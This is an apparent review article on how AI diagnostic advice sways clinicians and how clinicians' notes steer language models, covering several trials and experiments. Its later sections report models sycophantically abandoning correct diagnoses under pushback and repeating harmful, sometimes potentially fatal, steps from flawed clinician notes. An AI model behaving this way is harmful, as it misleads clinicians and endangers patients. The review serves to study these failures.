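The averages appear to cover all six vignettes, but both groups had unaltered advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the reasoning score on the other three must have been about 28 points lower in the group given flawed advice. The effect on physicians who read the flawed advice was probably larger, because some participants never consulted it.

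No group in this trial worked without AI, so these 28 points combine the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Physicians without a model scored 42.6% in the research team's earlier trial, but that trial tested different physicians, and the scores are comparable only if the vignettes and grading were equally demanding. The comparison therefore can't by itself establish that even a badly flawed assistant is better than none.

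An assistant that is wrong in half of all cases is also unusual. Physicians who notice one blunder may become suspicious and check the rest, which would make the measured effect too small. The researchers chose the errors, and a model's own mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than these. Cusacovich and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of a voice assistant by counting the mistakes it made on its own, but their estimate of excess agreement was much less certain.

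### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Physicians in the vignette trials did not learn during the session whether they were right. In practice, clinicians see patients get better or worse, and might learn from this that an assistant is unreliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments, with usable data from 223 people who said they were physicians. The researchers told participants that an AI had classified each patient as highly or barely sensitive to a new drug, but the experiments did not involve a language model.

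Each participant saw 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease, 30 with each label. They decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered. The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues defined the correct rating as the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

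| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled barely sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Useful drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Participants followed the labels when treating patients and still believed the labels after 60 outcomes that contradicted them. Those who received the useless drug also concluded that it worked.

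The participants' treatment decisions made the AI's mistake harder to notice. In the first experiment, an average participant treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 17 of the others. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would get better. This gap came entirely from giving the drug to one group more often, but anyone who compared the totals would have thought the AI was right. To discover the mistake, participants had to compare only the treated patients in the two groups.

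Lack of data is a weaker explanation for the second experiment's results. The average participant left about 19 of the 30 patients labelled barely sensitive untreated, and about 13 of these would have recovered on their own, the same rate as with the drug. Yet participants gave the drug an average rating of 47 for this group. Those who treated more of these patients tended to rate the drug higher. This is a correlation, but Vinas and colleagues think that treating often and seeing frequent recoveries creates the illusion that the treatment causes the recoveries.

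Vinas and colleagues discuss a more charitable explanation. Physicians learn to work within established classifications and protocols. These participants knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to suspect that the AI was untested, so deferring to it may have been a sensible way to choose whom to treat. This is a weaker defence of their final ratings, because by then they had seen the outcomes. The experiments are also very artificial, since real clinicians know their patients' histories and have more than two options. The researchers also had only the participants' word that they were physicians, given through the recruitment website's filter and again in the experiment.

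The labels might have had the same effect without the word "AI". These experiments did not test labels from a human source, but the same researchers had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public who were not told that the classification came from an AI. Sánchez cites another experiment in which physicians read the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Much of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general difficulty in judging advice.

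### Earlier evidence from mammograms

Some of the largest effects come from older research on medical images, which didn't test language models either. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each image. They believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

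| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

As in the planted-error trial, the drop reflects both the benefit of good suggestions and the harm of bad ones. The AI's error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than Sánchez would expect from a system in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The results are evidence that radiologists can be misled, but they do not reliably indicate how often this happens in a screening clinic.

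A smaller study did compare readers with and without AI advice. Ten readers from England's breast-screening service examined 60 mammography cases both ways. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they could see the AI's prompts. This finding resembles the missed clot in the breathlessness case, but Sánchez treats it as tentative because the study was small and the researchers had deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

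### Do experience and training protect?

In Dratsch's experiment, radiologists at all three experience levels scored about 80% when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, scores fell by 60 points among inexperienced radiologists and by 37 among very experienced ones. The very experienced radiologists presumably lost less because they could more often see for themselves that a suggestion didn't fit the image, but they still gave the correct rating less than half the time.

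The participants in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues had practised for more than ten years on average, and the labels still misled them. But the experiments deliberately used an imaginary disease, so the participants' expertise could not help them. These results are compatible with the radiologists' results if experience protects clinicians through what they know about the case at hand, but doesn't make them better at judging advice in general. An experienced surgeon who asks about a heart drug might then be about as vulnerable as a novice.

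Less direct evidence comes from *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a study of a decision aid for diagnosing autism in children. Clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the aid suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it didn't. Trainees and fully trained clinicians relied on it differently, and according to the paper, inexperienced clinicians could benefit most. Clinicians also tended to be more confident when the aid was switched on (p = 0.058, just short of statistical significance), but their confidence didn't depend on whether the aid was right.

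The US diagnosis trial also compared more and less experienced physicians, but the groups were too small for firm conclusions. The benefit of GPT-4 was 0.5 points for fully trained physicians and 3 points for those still in specialist training. It was 5 points for physicians who used a language model more than once a month, with a confidence interval from −7 to 16.

We still don't know whether AI training helps. In the planted-error trial, bad advice affected physicians even after 20 hours of training, but every participant had been trained, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. The group's earlier trial has the same problem. Its abstract presents the 27.5-point benefit as underscoring a "critical need for AI education", but all the physicians in that trial were trained too, so it measured the benefit of access to GPT-4o.

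The contrast with the 2-point benefit in the United States also doesn't show whether training made the difference. The American physicians had no comparable course, but they also used an older model and scored 74% without AI, which left them much less room to improve than a group that started at 43%. A convincing test would randomly assign physicians to training or no training, then give good advice to some in each group, bad advice to others and no advice to the rest.

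Being sceptical of AI may not protect clinicians from following its incorrect suggestions either. Vinas and colleagues expected participants to follow the AI's labels more closely if they considered it reliable or liked AI in general, but found no clear link in the experiment that measured this.

### When does an assistant do more good than harm?

Physicians can ignore good advice and follow bad advice because they can't tell the two apart. Sánchez suggests that this difficulty depends on the task. A radiologist can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it again, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. He presents this as a hypothesis, since no trial has tested it directly.

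A simple formula combines the effects of good and bad advice. Suppose an assistant is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases. Correct advice raises a physician's accuracy by *g* percentage points compared with working alone, and wrong advice lowers it by *l* points. The average change is then:

net change = (1 − e) × g − e × l

With invented values of 8 points for *g* and 14 for *l*, an assistant that is wrong in 10% of cases improves accuracy by 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 14, or 5.8 points. One that is wrong in half of cases lowers it by 3 points. The benefit falls to zero when the error rate, *e*, reaches *g*/(*g* + *l*), which here is 8/22, or about 36%.

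The values of *g* and *l* depend on how accurate the physician is without the assistant. Suppose she diagnoses 80% of cases correctly alone. Correct advice can help only in the 20% she would get wrong, and if it changes her mind in 40% of those, *g* is 8 points. Incorrect advice can hurt only in the 80% she would get right, and if it misleads her in 17.5% of those, *l* is 14 points. For an equally persuadable colleague who gets 90% right alone, *g* is 4 points and *l* is 15.75, so the assistant stops helping her once its error rate reaches about 20%. For one who gets 60% right, that threshold is about 60%.

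The same assistant can therefore help a novice and harm an expert, even if both follow it equally often. Experience offsets this only if the expert is also harder to mislead. (The calculation assumes that physicians do equally well alone on the cases the assistant gets right and the ones it gets wrong. If both tend to fail on the same hard cases, bad advice does less damage, because the physician would have been wrong anyway.)

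The planted-error trial cannot separate *g* from *l* because it had no group working without AI. One group faced an error rate of zero and the other an error rate of one-half, so under the formula the expected difference between them is half of *g* + *l*. A difference of 14 points makes the sum 28, as before. The assistant would stop helping at an error rate of 29% if *g* is 8 and *l* is 20, but at 71% if *g* is 20 and *l* is 8.

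A better model will usually lower the error rate, *e*, but it may raise the harm from wrong advice, *l*, if physicians check its advice less. Suppose the error rate falls from 20% to 10% while the harm from each kind of wrong advice rises from 14 to 40 points. The net benefit would shrink slightly, from 3.6 to 3.2 points, even though the model made half as many errors.

### Harms that a good average can hide

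The net change in correct diagnoses gives every diagnosis equal weight. For 1,000 patients and the assistant that is wrong in 10% of cases, the formula predicts about 72 extra correct diagnoses from good advice and 14 extra mistakes from bad advice, an improvement of 58. But most of the 72 patients may have had minor illnesses that would have cleared up even if misdiagnosed, while the 14 may have had blood clots. If an average extra mistake does more than about five times as much harm as an average extra correct diagnosis prevents (72/14 is 5.1), patients overall are worse off with the assistant, even though their physicians are more accurate.

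The assistant's errors may also be concentrated in particular groups of patients. Suppose one in ten patients has a disease that presents unusually, and the assistant is wrong in 60% of their cases but only 10% of everyone else's. Accuracy would fall by 5.2 points for the patients with unusual presentations and rise by 5.8 points for the rest. Average accuracy would still rise by 4.7 points, so a trial that reported only the average would make the assistant look like a success.

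Few trials measure such harms, but the management trial included an exploratory analysis of how likely each answer was to harm a patient and how badly. The likelihood of harm was high for 4.2% of answers with GPT-4 and 2.9% without it, and medium for 8.5% with GPT-4 and 11.4% without it. Answers that could cause severe harm were about equally common in both groups, at 7.7% with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* fairly concludes that there was little or no difference. But with 92 physicians and five cases, the trial could easily have missed a small increase in dangerous advice. Its main score also didn't penalise wrong answers, so it would not have fallen if a physician added a harmful step to an otherwise good plan.

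## What is different about live conversation?

In several of the trials above, physicians could chat freely with a model, but the researchers scored only the physicians' final written answers, which can't show which part of the exchange changed a physician's mind. Suppose the physician with the breathless patient had an assistant that listened to the visit. It could put "heart failure" on her screen while the man was still describing his symptoms and prompt her to ask how many pillows he sleeps on. It could explain that his swollen ankles fit the diagnosis. If she objected that he had recently had knee surgery, it could reply that his calves aren't tender and mention heart failure again in every later message.

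In a live conversation, an assistant can give reasons, make suggestions early, suggest questions, answer a clinician's objections and repeat itself. A fixed suggestion can only give reasons. Researchers have measured how written reasons affect clinicians. They have also tested early suggestions and suggested questions during a consultation, but only together. There seem to be no comparable measurements of what happens when an assistant answers a clinician's objections or repeats itself.

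### Advice during the consultation

The Spanish study of a voice-based assistant comes closest to this scene. In April and May 2025, 13 family physicians working from home each saw 20 simulated patients through a headset. A separate program, also built on GPT-4o, played the patient and answered only what the physician asked. Physicians could request physical examination findings but no laboratory tests or scans.

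The assistant listened but did not speak, and physicians could ignore its display but couldn't argue with it. The display listed diagnoses and suggested questions, along with short reasons and proposed examinations. The study therefore measures the combined effect of early advice, suggested questions and brief reasons, and can't show how much each contributed.

Accuracy within three diagnoses improved by 12.3 points, from 62.3% to 74.6% (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). When only the first answer counted, the difference was 9.2 points and could be due to chance (−1.0 to 20.1). Consultations with the display lasted about 35 seconds longer on average, but the benefit remained after Cusacovich and colleagues adjusted for duration.

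Neither group in the Spanish study could look anything up elsewhere, whereas the comparison groups in the US trials of GPT-4 had their usual reference sources. Some of the benefit in Spain may therefore come from having any source of information at all, and a physician who already uses a good reference might gain less.

The benefit seemed to depend heavily on how hard the case was. The display raised accuracy by 43.9 points in the hardest quarter of cases but lowered it by 7.7 points in the easiest quarter. This would fit the earlier calculation that an assistant helps most where physicians do badly alone. But the researchers counted a case as hard if physicians without the display often got it wrong, and there were only about three such consultations per case. Another group of physicians without the display would probably do better on cases that had looked hard by chance, and worse on cases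 that had looked easy by chance. Cusacovich and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the pattern as an idea for further research.

In a 2015 experiment with family doctors, fixed suggestions improved accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped if they came afterwards (cited in Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). An assistant that listens to the visit can make suggestions that early. This could also make its mistakes more influential, but the experiment didn't measure the harm of wrong suggestions.

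### Did visible mistakes mislead the physicians?

The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. In these cases, clinicians agreed with it 55.8% of the time when the display was visible and 38.8% when it was hidden, a difference of 17 percentage points (confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8). The odds ratio was 2.08 (0.89 to 5.19).

The study was too small to establish or rule out overreliance. A difference of this size could arise by chance even if the display had no effect, but the data are also compatible with the display misleading physicians in more than a third of these cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 17-point difference, a study would need roughly 130 consultations with wrong suggestions in each group, even if every consultation were independent of the others. This one had 51 with the display visible and 47 with it hidden.

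An earlier version of the paper presented its results with more certainty. In *A Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the abstract they submitted in June, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) reported an odds ratio of 1.94 with an interval from 1.11 to 3.41, which is statistically significant by the usual standard. The version published in September has a slightly higher estimate but a much wider interval, and the benefit fell from 15.3 points to 12.3. The abstract described the comparison group as "usual care", whereas the published paper reports that this group lacked the resources physicians normally have. Readers who saw only the abstract would have been too confident in both the benefit and the harm.

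The published counts allow a further comparison, between physicians' response to right suggestions and their response to wrong ones:

| Physician's first diagnosis matched the leading suggestion | Display hidden | Display visible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion was right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) | 18 points |
| Suggestion was wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) | 16 points |

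Physicians seem to have moved towards the assistant's suggestions by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, though these figures are unadjusted. If so, the overall benefit came from the assistant being right more often than wrong, not from physicians picking out its good suggestions.

Wrong suggestions may have replaced correct diagnoses. Physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 61 consultations with the assistant's display hidden and 79 with it visible. Subtracting the cases where they matched a right suggestion leaves 14 correct diagnoses out of 47 (30%) when the assistant was wrong and hidden, and 6 out of 51 (12%) when it was wrong and visible. This assumes that graders marked every match with a right suggestion as correct, and the two sets of consultations weren't strictly comparable, so the difference is a reason to run a larger study and not a finding in itself.

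The manufacturer, Medsys AI, is listed among the paper's affiliations and supplied the licence for the assistant. Blinded judging and open data limited how far this connection could have influenced the results. The three physicians who judged the diagnoses didn't know which consultations had the display, and the researchers published their data and analysis code for others to check. However, the researchers still chose the cases and the comparison group.

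### What clinicians do turn by turn

Typed conversation differs because the clinician decides when to start it. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 US clinicians, half of them still in training, think aloud as they worked through two difficult cases. One patient was a woman with transplanted lungs, pneumonia, failing kidneys and a severe penicillin allergy, who needed a new antibiotic. The other was a man with a transplanted kidney and septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. The clinicians could consult a language model by text.

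Exchanges were typically short. One clinician stated a complete antibiotic plan aloud and then asked the model only about the vancomycin dose for a patient with kidney disease. The reply ran to several paragraphs and included alternative treatments. The clinician scrolled to the dosing information, stopped reading and went back to the case.

Clinicians used the model to look up facts in 86% of the encounters. They gave it a detailed account of the case in 82%, but in 70% they scanned the reply for a drug name, a number or a sign of agreement instead of reading it through. One clinician described looking for "the part that tells me if what I'm doing is okay". They asked a follow-up question in about 40% of encounters.

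These habits could protect clinicians from being steered. A physician who has already made a plan and wants only a dose is unlikely to adopt a new diagnosis from the fourth paragraph of a response, but she is also unlikely to notice a good objection to her plan there. This kind of reading is a plausible explanation for why physicians with GPT-4 scored so far below GPT-4 alone in the US diagnosis trial, which left the gap unexplained. Clinicians who look for agreement face another risk, because a sycophantic model will readily agree with them.

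The way clinicians start the conversation seems to affect how carefully they read. The researchers changed the procedure for the first case so that the last five participants wrote a note, as if consulting a specialist, and used it as their prompt. These clinicians checked whether the reply had identified the patient's main problem, and they criticised its advice in detail. One complained that the model had listed assessing the patient's circulation as a step when it should have told her to give him oxygen.

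The evidence for this effect is thin. The five clinicians were different people from the first seven, and the researchers guided their sessions more closely. The percentages describe at most 24 sessions (12 clinicians with two cases each). Rahdari and colleagues did not score the decisions, so it is unclear whether reading a reply critically led to better treatment.

The clinicians didn't use voice during the cases, but they talked about it in interviews. Some liked the idea of an assistant that listens and takes notes. One who already used a transcription tool said it sometimes confused the speakers, for instance by attributing her remark about a swollen hand to the patient. Such a mistake would matter more in an assistant that also suggests diagnoses, because it could treat a physician's guess as a symptom the patient had reported.

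Rahdari and colleagues argue that spoken replies are poorly suited to decisions because listeners have to hear them in order and can't skim. By the same reasoning, a clinician who can't skip the explanation may be more exposed to it. This study did not test whether that makes spoken advice more influential.

### Do reasons help clinicians catch mistakes?

An explanation might help a physician find the faulty step in the assistant's reasoning, or it might only make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. Spitzer and colleagues tested this with 101 US radiologists in November and December 2025. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from brief descriptions and scans taken from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

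The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without a model. The others saw advice from an early 2024 version of GPT-4 in one of three formats. The first gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. The third showed step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis (chain-of-thought). The researchers left the model's mistakes in the text.

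| Format of advice | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice (95% confidence interval) | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis (24 radiologists) | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses (30) | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning (23) | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

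(The ranges cover advice whose explanation was correct and advice whose explanation contained errors. For the list, "followed" means giving its first diagnosis.)

When the model was right, following it meant answering correctly, so the fourth column also gives the radiologists' accuracy in those cases. When the model was wrong, their accuracy was at most the share who rejected its diagnosis, which was about 70% with step-by-step reasoning and between 20% and 37% with the list. Their accuracy may have been much lower, because a radiologist can reject one wrong diagnosis and give another.

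Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge when to trust the model. The comparison with the five-item list supports this, but the comparison with the single diagnosis supports it much less, because radiologists in both groups followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time. Those who saw the reasoning did better mainly because they followed correct diagnoses slightly more often and the model gave them 16 correct diagnoses out of 20 instead of 15.

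The radiologists also don't seem to have checked the reasoning closely. Among those who saw it, 94.0% followed a correct diagnosis when the explanation contained errors, compared with 90.8% when the explanation was correct. If they had been checking each step, the errors should have made them more hesitant.

The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the AI's accuracy in two ways. In a statistical model that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning had about 1.7 times the odds of a correct answer compared with those who saw a single diagnosis. A second analysis included only cases where the AI was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with a single diagnosis, and reasoning no longer had a significant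 advantage. This analysis left out the cases in which the formats differed most, so it may have hidden a real effect. The results give some support to the claim that step-by-step reasoning improves accuracy, but only weak support to the claim that it exposes errors.

The list's poor performance is more surprising, since clinicians learn to write differential diagnoses so that they don't settle on an answer too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set. They cite research on fault trees, diagrams of everything that could cause a failure, in which people underestimated how much a diagram had left out. In the breathlessness case, a list of five heart and lung diseases could look thorough even if it omitted a clot. But the experiment didn't test this explanation, and the figures for wrong advice rest on few cases, since the model's first choice was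 wrong in only seven cases for the list, five for the single diagnosis and four for the step-by-step reasoning. The list may also have done worse because some of its wrong diagnoses were more tempting.

The published rates also include wrong diagnoses that radiologists would have given without advice, so they don't measure how much agreement the advice added. This affects the list most, because an 80% match with a wrong answer could result from a misleading scan as well as a misleading model.

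The reasoning a model writes doesn't necessarily describe how it arrived at its answer. A physician can check whether the steps make medical sense, but sensible steps don't prove that the model relied on them. The radiologists also couldn't question the model, so the experiment measured the effect of written reasons alone.

### Citations and stated confidence

Clinicians value citations as reasons, and a citation can increase trust in wrong advice as well as right advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model's help. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time.

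Physicians followed advice more often when it had a supporting citation, whether the advice was correct or not. Without one, they adopted 34% of the correct recommendations that they needed and resisted 92% of the incorrect ones. With one, they adopted 77% and resisted 35%. The researchers sorted the advice by whether it had this support, so the two sets of questions may also have differed in other ways.

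Wrong advice can come with a genuine citation because the citation may support a different claim from the one that is wrong. A heart failure guideline supports giving a diuretic to a patient with heart failure. The assistant's mistake was concluding that the breathless man had heart failure, which the guideline can't establish.

The formula from the previous section shows when citations would do more good than harm, if they caused the whole difference. A physician who is right 70.8% of the time alone would gain 9.9 points from correct advice without a supporting citation and lose 5.7 points from wrong advice. With a citation, the gain would be 22.5 points and the loss 46.0. For a model that is wrong in 10% of cases, the average benefit would rise from 8.4 to 15.6 points, so citations would be well worth having. Above an error rate of about 24%, they would do more harm than good. (As before,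 this assumes that the physician does equally well alone on the cases the model gets right and wrong.)

The articles that medical search tools retrieve should make their answers more accurate, but a physician who sees a real reference may check the answer less carefully and miss the remaining errors. She would need to ask whether the reference exists and also whether it applies to her patient.

An assistant could instead tell clinicians how certain it is, but clinicians in the study by Rahdari and colleagues disliked this. The model sometimes ranked diagnoses as "most likely", "less likely" and "rare but possible". One clinician scrolled through one of these rankings and asked, "Okay, but which one would you actually do?" Another, shown a design that displayed percentages, said that a confidence of 63% didn't correspond to any decision she made. A third thought such figures were falsely precise.

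Their complaint is partly reasonable. When a language model gives a diagnosis a 63% probability, that figure may have little to do with how often the model is right, and a clinician can't tell from a percentage what to do next. But a clinician who reduces every ranking to a single recommendation is no longer reminded that a clot is still possible. Showing uncertainty on the screen may therefore do little good unless it is tied to an action, such as a test that would distinguish the two diagnoses.

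These opinions about wording and displays don't show how expressed confidence changes decisions. To measure that, researchers would have to give clinicians the same diagnoses, some of them wrong, in both confident and hesitant wording. Neither the radiology experiment nor the Spanish study did this, and the autism study described earlier measured clinicians' own confidence, not the effect of confident wording.

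### Repetition and objections

An assistant that updates its advice throughout a visit may display the same diagnosis dozens of times. Repetition could make the diagnosis easier to recall, which would strengthen an anchor if the memory-based account of anchoring is right. This effect on clinicians is still a hypothesis. In the Spanish study, a wrong suggestion could stay on the screen for minutes, but the researchers didn't vary how long or how often it appeared.

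A repeated suggestion adds almost no new evidence if the assistant bases it on the same facts. In the earlier calculation, a physician put the chance of a clot at 20%, and the assistant's failure to mention one justified lowering it to about 6%. If a second reply based on the same facts also doesn't mention a clot, her estimate should stay near 6%. If she mistakenly treats that reply as independent evidence, she multiplies her odds by 0.25 again, from 1:16 to 1:64, and her estimate drops to about 1.5%. Counting a third reply the same way would lower it to 0.4%. She could then decide against a scan because she counted one opinion three times, even if the rest of her reasoning was correct.

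A later reply deserves weight if it takes account of a new finding, but a live display mixes such replies with ones that don't. A diagnosis that is still ranked first after five minutes may have remained consistent with several new facts, or the physician's questions may have produced no facts that could have changed its rank.

The remaining difference is that a conversational assistant can respond to objections. When the physician mentions the knee operation, a chatbot can rebut her at once, which a fixed printout can't do. Some clinicians in the study by Rahdari and colleagues challenged the model, including one who thought its summary should have emphasised the patient's breathing. But the study didn't measure how often a reply to an objection changed a clinician's mind.

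Evidence that AI can win arguments comes from outside medicine. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, could change people's views on UK policies or persuade them to donate to charity. The AI systems shifted policy views by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. This advantage seemed to come from how much information the systems could supply, because it disappeared when the researchers limited one system to short messages at human speed and compared it with debaters who had received extra coaching.

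The people in these experiments weren't clinicians judging cases, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. A physician has professional knowledge and a patient she can examine, and if she skims long replies, extra information may have less effect on her. It would be unwise to apply the figures to medicine, but they do show that a long, fast and well-informed rebuttal can persuade people. The same experiment with clinicians is still missing and would be worth running. It would also need to record how the assistant responds when challenged, since models sometimes give up a correct answer because the clinician disagrees.

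## Does the clinician also steer the assistant?

A clinician can change an assistant's answer without arguing. Suppose the physician with the breathless patient ends her summary by saying that she suspects heart failure, or possibly pneumonia, and plans to start a diuretic. A language model generates each word of its reply based on all the text before it, which now includes her opinion. This content steering is harder to notice than open flattery because, if the reply recommends treating heart failure, she can't tell whether the model reached that diagnosis from the findings or repeated hers.

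Researchers can measure content steering the same way they measure excess agreement, with the roles reversed. They give the model a case with and without a clinician's notes and compare the answers.

### The same case with and without a clinician's notes

In an experiment in December 2025 and January 2026, researchers did this with 61 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published over the previous two years. They tested eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much step-by-step reasoning a model did before answering. Newer models have since overtaken most of the eight models.

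The researchers tested each model on the case alone, with an expert's notes, and with flawed notes. The expert's notes gave a differential diagnosis and next steps, taken from the journal's published discussion. To make the flawed notes, the researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from the expert's list and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced clinician might propose. One patient had pernicious anaemia, a failure to absorb vitamin B12. The expert's notes listed that disease and a B12 test. The flawed notes left out both and suggested high-dose steroids, antibiotics, a full-body scan and sending the patient home with iron tablets.

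The researchers gave the models standing instructions to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician. But the clinician's notes were in the prompt and could still influence the answers. Because a model's answers vary, the researchers ran every case 20 times in each condition. Another model, GPT-5.1, compared the answers with the notes, and a clinician who checked samples of its comparisons found few mistakes.

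With the expert notes, the share of answers that contained at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For next steps, it rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The first figure in each pair shows how much a model and an expert agree without the notes, so only the increase is evidence of steering.

The models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often after receiving expert notes, and all 21 configurations improved. The notes contained the correct diagnosis, and a model that copied their whole list of diagnoses would have scored 100%, so the improvement doesn't show that the notes helped the models reason. The models also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often, which is harder to explain by copying alone.

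After flawed notes, the models listed the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average, and the fall was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. They omitted diagnoses they would have found alone, apparently because the clinician had not mentioned them. The notes didn't argue against the correct diagnosis or add a false one. The instructions asked for only three to seven diagnoses, so the clinician's suggestions may have left no room for others. In the case of the breathless patient, a physician who forgets about a clot would make the assistant more likely to leave it out too.

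### How much the models differed

The average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Correct diagnosis listed: case only | With expert notes | With flawed notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5% | 87.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 75.5% | 95.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5, most reasoning | 82.5% | 96.8% | 80.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no extended reasoning | 70.5% | 89.8% | 67.3% |
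| Gemini 3 Pro, most reasoning | 78.9% | 88.1% | 79.1% |

GPT-4o, the 2024 model used in several of the physician trials described earlier, lost 29.8 points when given flawed notes, while Gemini 3 Pro lost none. Gemini 3 Pro also gained only 9 points from expert notes, compared with 35 for GPT-4o, although GPT-4o had more room to improve. In the GPT-5 family, the loss from flawed notes shrank steadily as the amount of reasoning increased.

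Flawed notes may have affected some models less partly because those models had seen the published cases during training. The researchers compared cases from before and after each model's training cutoff and reported no significant advantage for the older ones. Their supplementary table contradicts this for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Flawed notes did not lower its score on cases published before its cutoff, but reduced it from 66.0% to 58.5% on later cases. Across the 17 configurations that allowed the comparison, flawed notes lowered scores by an average of about five points more on later cases than on earlier ones. New patients are never in the training data, so the figures for later cases are probably the better guide to practice.

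The researchers had written the flawed notes themselves, so they also tested GPT-4o with notes that real clinicians had submitted for the six vignettes in an earlier US diagnosis trial by Goh and colleagues. In 25 of the 92 submissions, the clinician had missed both the diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. These submissions covered five vignettes. GPT-4o still listed the correct diagnosis every time on three of them, but its success rate fell from 100% to 77.5% on the fourth and from 90.0% to 2.2% on the fifth. A real clinician's mistake can therefore make the model almost always miss a diagnosis it usually finds, though this result comes from nine clinicians' notes on a single case.

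### Repeating harmful steps

Clinicians rated how much harm each flawed next step could do, using a scale from the World Health Organization. They judged 246 steps to be harmful. The table shows how many of these steps the models repeated, averaged over the 21 configurations:

| Worst likely result of the step | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half of runs |
|---|---|---|
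| Mild harm | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate harm | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe harm | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The models repeated the most dangerous steps less often, but they still repeated about a third of the potentially fatal ones at least once. A clinician normally asks only once, so her risk is lower than the figures in the middle column. For example, a step that a model repeats in 5% of runs has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs.

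These percentages also include steps that a model might have recommended without the notes. The scoring covered the whole reply, including a final part where the instructions asked the model to combine its own plan with the clinician's and label the source of each item. Some repeated steps may therefore have been labelled as the clinician's, which would make them easier to spot. But the scorer counted a step only if the model endorsed it, so the model was still recommending something harmful even when it labelled the step.

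### What happens when the clinician argues

In the next part of the experiment, the simulated clinician openly disagreed with the model. The researchers continued the conversations in which the model had seen expert notes and listed the correct diagnosis, and asked it to choose one final answer. The clinician then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly, giving five supporting reasons each time.

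Corrigibility is the share of initially wrong models that switched to the correct diagnosis, and resilience is the share of initially correct models that kept their answer. An ideal assistant would score 100% on both.

| Model | Corrigibility | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5, four reasoning settings | 26.3–27.5% | 92.7–94.4% |
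| Qwen3, reasoning version | 11.9% | 93.4% |

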